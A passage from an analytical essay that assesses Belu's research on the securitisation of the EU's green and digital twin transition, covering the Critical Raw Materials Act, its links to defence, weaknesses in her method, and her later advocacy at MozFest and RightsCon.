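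First, during the pandemic, factories that kept little stock ran short of parts, including the semiconductors that green technology needs, and politicians began to talk about depending less on global suppliers. The EU also directed recovery money to the green and digital transition, which tied the transition to economic security.

When Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, Europe turned out to lack ammunition and the raw materials to make it. The Commission started to describe these materials as necessary for defence and space as well as for the green and digital transition. The European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic service joined the discussion, and NATO was pursuing net-zero military operations.

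The United States and China were fighting a trade war, and American subsidies for green industry threatened to draw investment away from Europe. The EU responded with a plan to make more clean technology at home and secure the supplies for it. Belu also interprets the EU's 2024 tariffs of up to 37.6% on Chinese electric cars as a show of allegiance to the United States, which had raised its own to 100%. That interpretation is doubtful, because the EU based its rates on the subsidies it found Chinese manufacturers were receiving, and it had its own car industry to protect.

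Belu calls the overall change securitisation, which means presenting a political question as a matter of security. This can change who decides the question and which measures seem justified. She dates the defence element to 2022, but her own media study found that Breton and his colleague Margrethe Vestager linked "tech sovereignty" to space and defence in 2021, so the war probably sped up a change that had already begun.

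### Breton, batteries and ammunition

On 16 March 2023, the European Commission proposed the Critical Raw Materials Act. Under the proposal, by 2030 the EU would mine at least 10% of the strategic raw materials it used each year, process 40% and recycle 15%. It would get no more than 65% of any one material from a single non-EU country.

*Critical Raw Materials* (2023), the European Commission's press release for the proposal, quotes four Commission leaders. Von der Leyen mentioned wind power, hydrogen storage and batteries. Vestager and the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke of green industry and trade. Only Breton mentioned weapons, in a list that ran from solar panels and heat pumps to "chips, pharmaceuticals, ammunition". The next day *Le Monde* carried a catchier version, in which he said there would be no batteries without lithium, no wind turbines without rare earths and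 no munitions without tungsten.

Breton's comparison makes three separate supply problems sound like one, although a tungsten shortage doesn't prevent battery production. The proposal did treat the materials alike, however, by putting those needed for green and digital technology on the same list of strategic raw materials as those needed for defence and space. Selected projects could get a mining permit within 24 months and help with finance. A tungsten mine supplying an ammunition factory could therefore benefit from a law that von der Leyen was promoting using the example of wind turbines.

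This is Belu's best example, because the link is in the law as well as in the speeches. The act has been in force since May 2024, and the Council of the EU's *The critical raw materials act* still justifies it with clean energy, chips, space and defence together. But the example doesn't show that defence was the main purpose, and three of the four leaders didn't mention it.

### Did the change in language change anything else?

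Belu's method is better suited to finding out what officials said, and when they began to say it, than why. After February 2022 European politicians talked more about defence in almost every field, so a study of farming or transport policy might have found the same shift. She would have needed to compare the twin transition with another subject to show that the shift was specific to it. A count of how many of the 400 items mentioned defence in each year would also have helped.

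Belu's method partly determined some of her conclusions. She planned to search for politicians she had picked in advance as "storytellers", so it isn't surprising that a few commissioners dominate the story. She also used critical discourse analysis, which assumes that political elites often shape public language to their own advantage, so the study can illustrate that assumption but can't test it.

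She acknowledges other limits. Meltwater's automatic tagging produces errors, and she had to exclude stray results about the EU's "green digital" vaccine passport. She left out print, social media and the year 2024, and didn't analyse national coverage in depth, even in Germany. She also says she made her choices from inside the "Brussels bubble".

None of this research tracked spending, so it can't show whether climate funds went to defence. That would require comparing budgets before and after the change. The Commission's 2022 warning makes such a shift plausible but doesn't show that it happened. In 2025 the EU changed its rules to let governments move regional development money to defence. That is closer to what critics describe, but it came after Belu's study and doesn't show that talk of a twin transition was the cause.

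### Why supply security might help the climate

Many people in EU policy would accept much of Belu's description but see nothing wrong with what she describes. Defard (2024), in *Strengthening EU green sovereignty through the Critical Raw Materials Act*, argues that the energy transition needs a new approach to industrial and energy security, because Europe can't build enough batteries or wind turbines without critical raw materials. The danger is real, as China has restricted exports of graphite, gallium, tungsten and rare earths since 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Critical raw materials*. China also supplies more than 90% of the EU's rare earth magnets, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the RESourceEU Action Plan*, and many wind turbines and electric cars depend on such magnets.

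Defence is also a legitimate aim, especially with a war in a neighbouring country. At an event held by EUISS, the EU's security think tank, energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen argued that Europe could no longer treat energy, climate and defence separately. A wind turbine cuts emissions by the same amount even if the mine that supplies its raw materials also supplies an arms factory.

Belu is also too quick to dismiss the case for mining in Europe. In May 2022 Breton criticised Europeans for relying on distant mines and ignoring how the materials were produced. Belu finds this sudden concern about foreign mines suspicious, and uses the term "green extractivism" for mining that politicians justify on environmental grounds. Breton may have had mixed motives. But if the objection is that poorer countries bear the harm of Europe's consumption, mining more in Europe is a partial answer. It is only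 partial because the Commission accepts that the EU will always import most of these materials.

Her criticism is stronger where the aims compete. A government can't spend the same euro on home insulation and on artillery, and an army and a car maker may want the same magnets. Calling both purposes strategic doesn't settle which comes first. It also draws attention away from the cheaper option of needing fewer materials.

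### From the workshop to RightsCon

Belu took these ideas to other campaigners on 12 June 2024 at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, in Amsterdam. She ran a one-hour session with Becky Kazansky of the University of Amsterdam. The twenty participants included technologists, designers, researchers and funders from Europe, the United States, the Philippines and North Africa. They discussed whether the reasoning behind green technology holds up, what people use the technology for, and where its materials come from.

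A strong majority agreed that the harm falls mainly on marginalised communities and on countries that did the least to cause climate change. This is weak evidence, since the advance description in MozFest's *Challenging the techno-solutionism of the Twin Transition* (2024) had already made much the same argument. Another, harder problem was raised: if Dutch residents keep out a huge data centre, the company may build it in a poorer country. The group found some examples of cooperation across borders, including links between opponents of pollution from electric car production in Germany and anti-mining groups in Chile.

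In December 2024 EDRi published *EU's twin transition in crisis*, Belu and Kazansky's account of the session. Belu was then leading the research for EDRi's next long-term strategy. She and Kazansky accept that many green technologies have a place in a sustainable economy, but argue that these technologies will add to existing harms unless societies give up limitless growth. They also write that funds for the climate and digital transitions are "increasingly diverted" to the military industry. They link to other critical work but give no figures, and Belu's own study can't supply them.

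Her talk at a summer school on sustainable computing was titled *How EU's techno-solutionism helped militarise the green agenda*, which is also a stronger causal claim than her research supports. The Green Web Foundation says she has since also raised the subject with funders and become more confident about bringing up "green militarism" among digital rights groups.

Belu addressed AI as well as climate at RightsCon 2025, a large digital rights conference in Taipei. EDRi (2025) advertised a workshop there on 27 February, with Belu and four other speakers, on how false claims of security and sustainability in technology supply chains contribute to environmental destruction and military aggression. Mathlouthi (2025), who works for the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, describes a similar discussion in Taipei three days earlier, about armies that adopt AI in the name of sustainability.

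The MozFest article names AI among the technologies that institutions promote as green, and the Commission does expect it to save fuel by improving traffic management. *Realities of the Twin Transition* (Nitschke, 2023), a separate study of EU strategy documents, supports this part of Belu's criticism. It found that the EU treats digitalisation as essential to the green transition, which steers debate towards efficiency and away from deeper change. Belu's account also presents AI as a military technology, and as one that could make governments more dependent on a few large companies. Her media study didn't look at AI separately, so it adds little evidence on these points.
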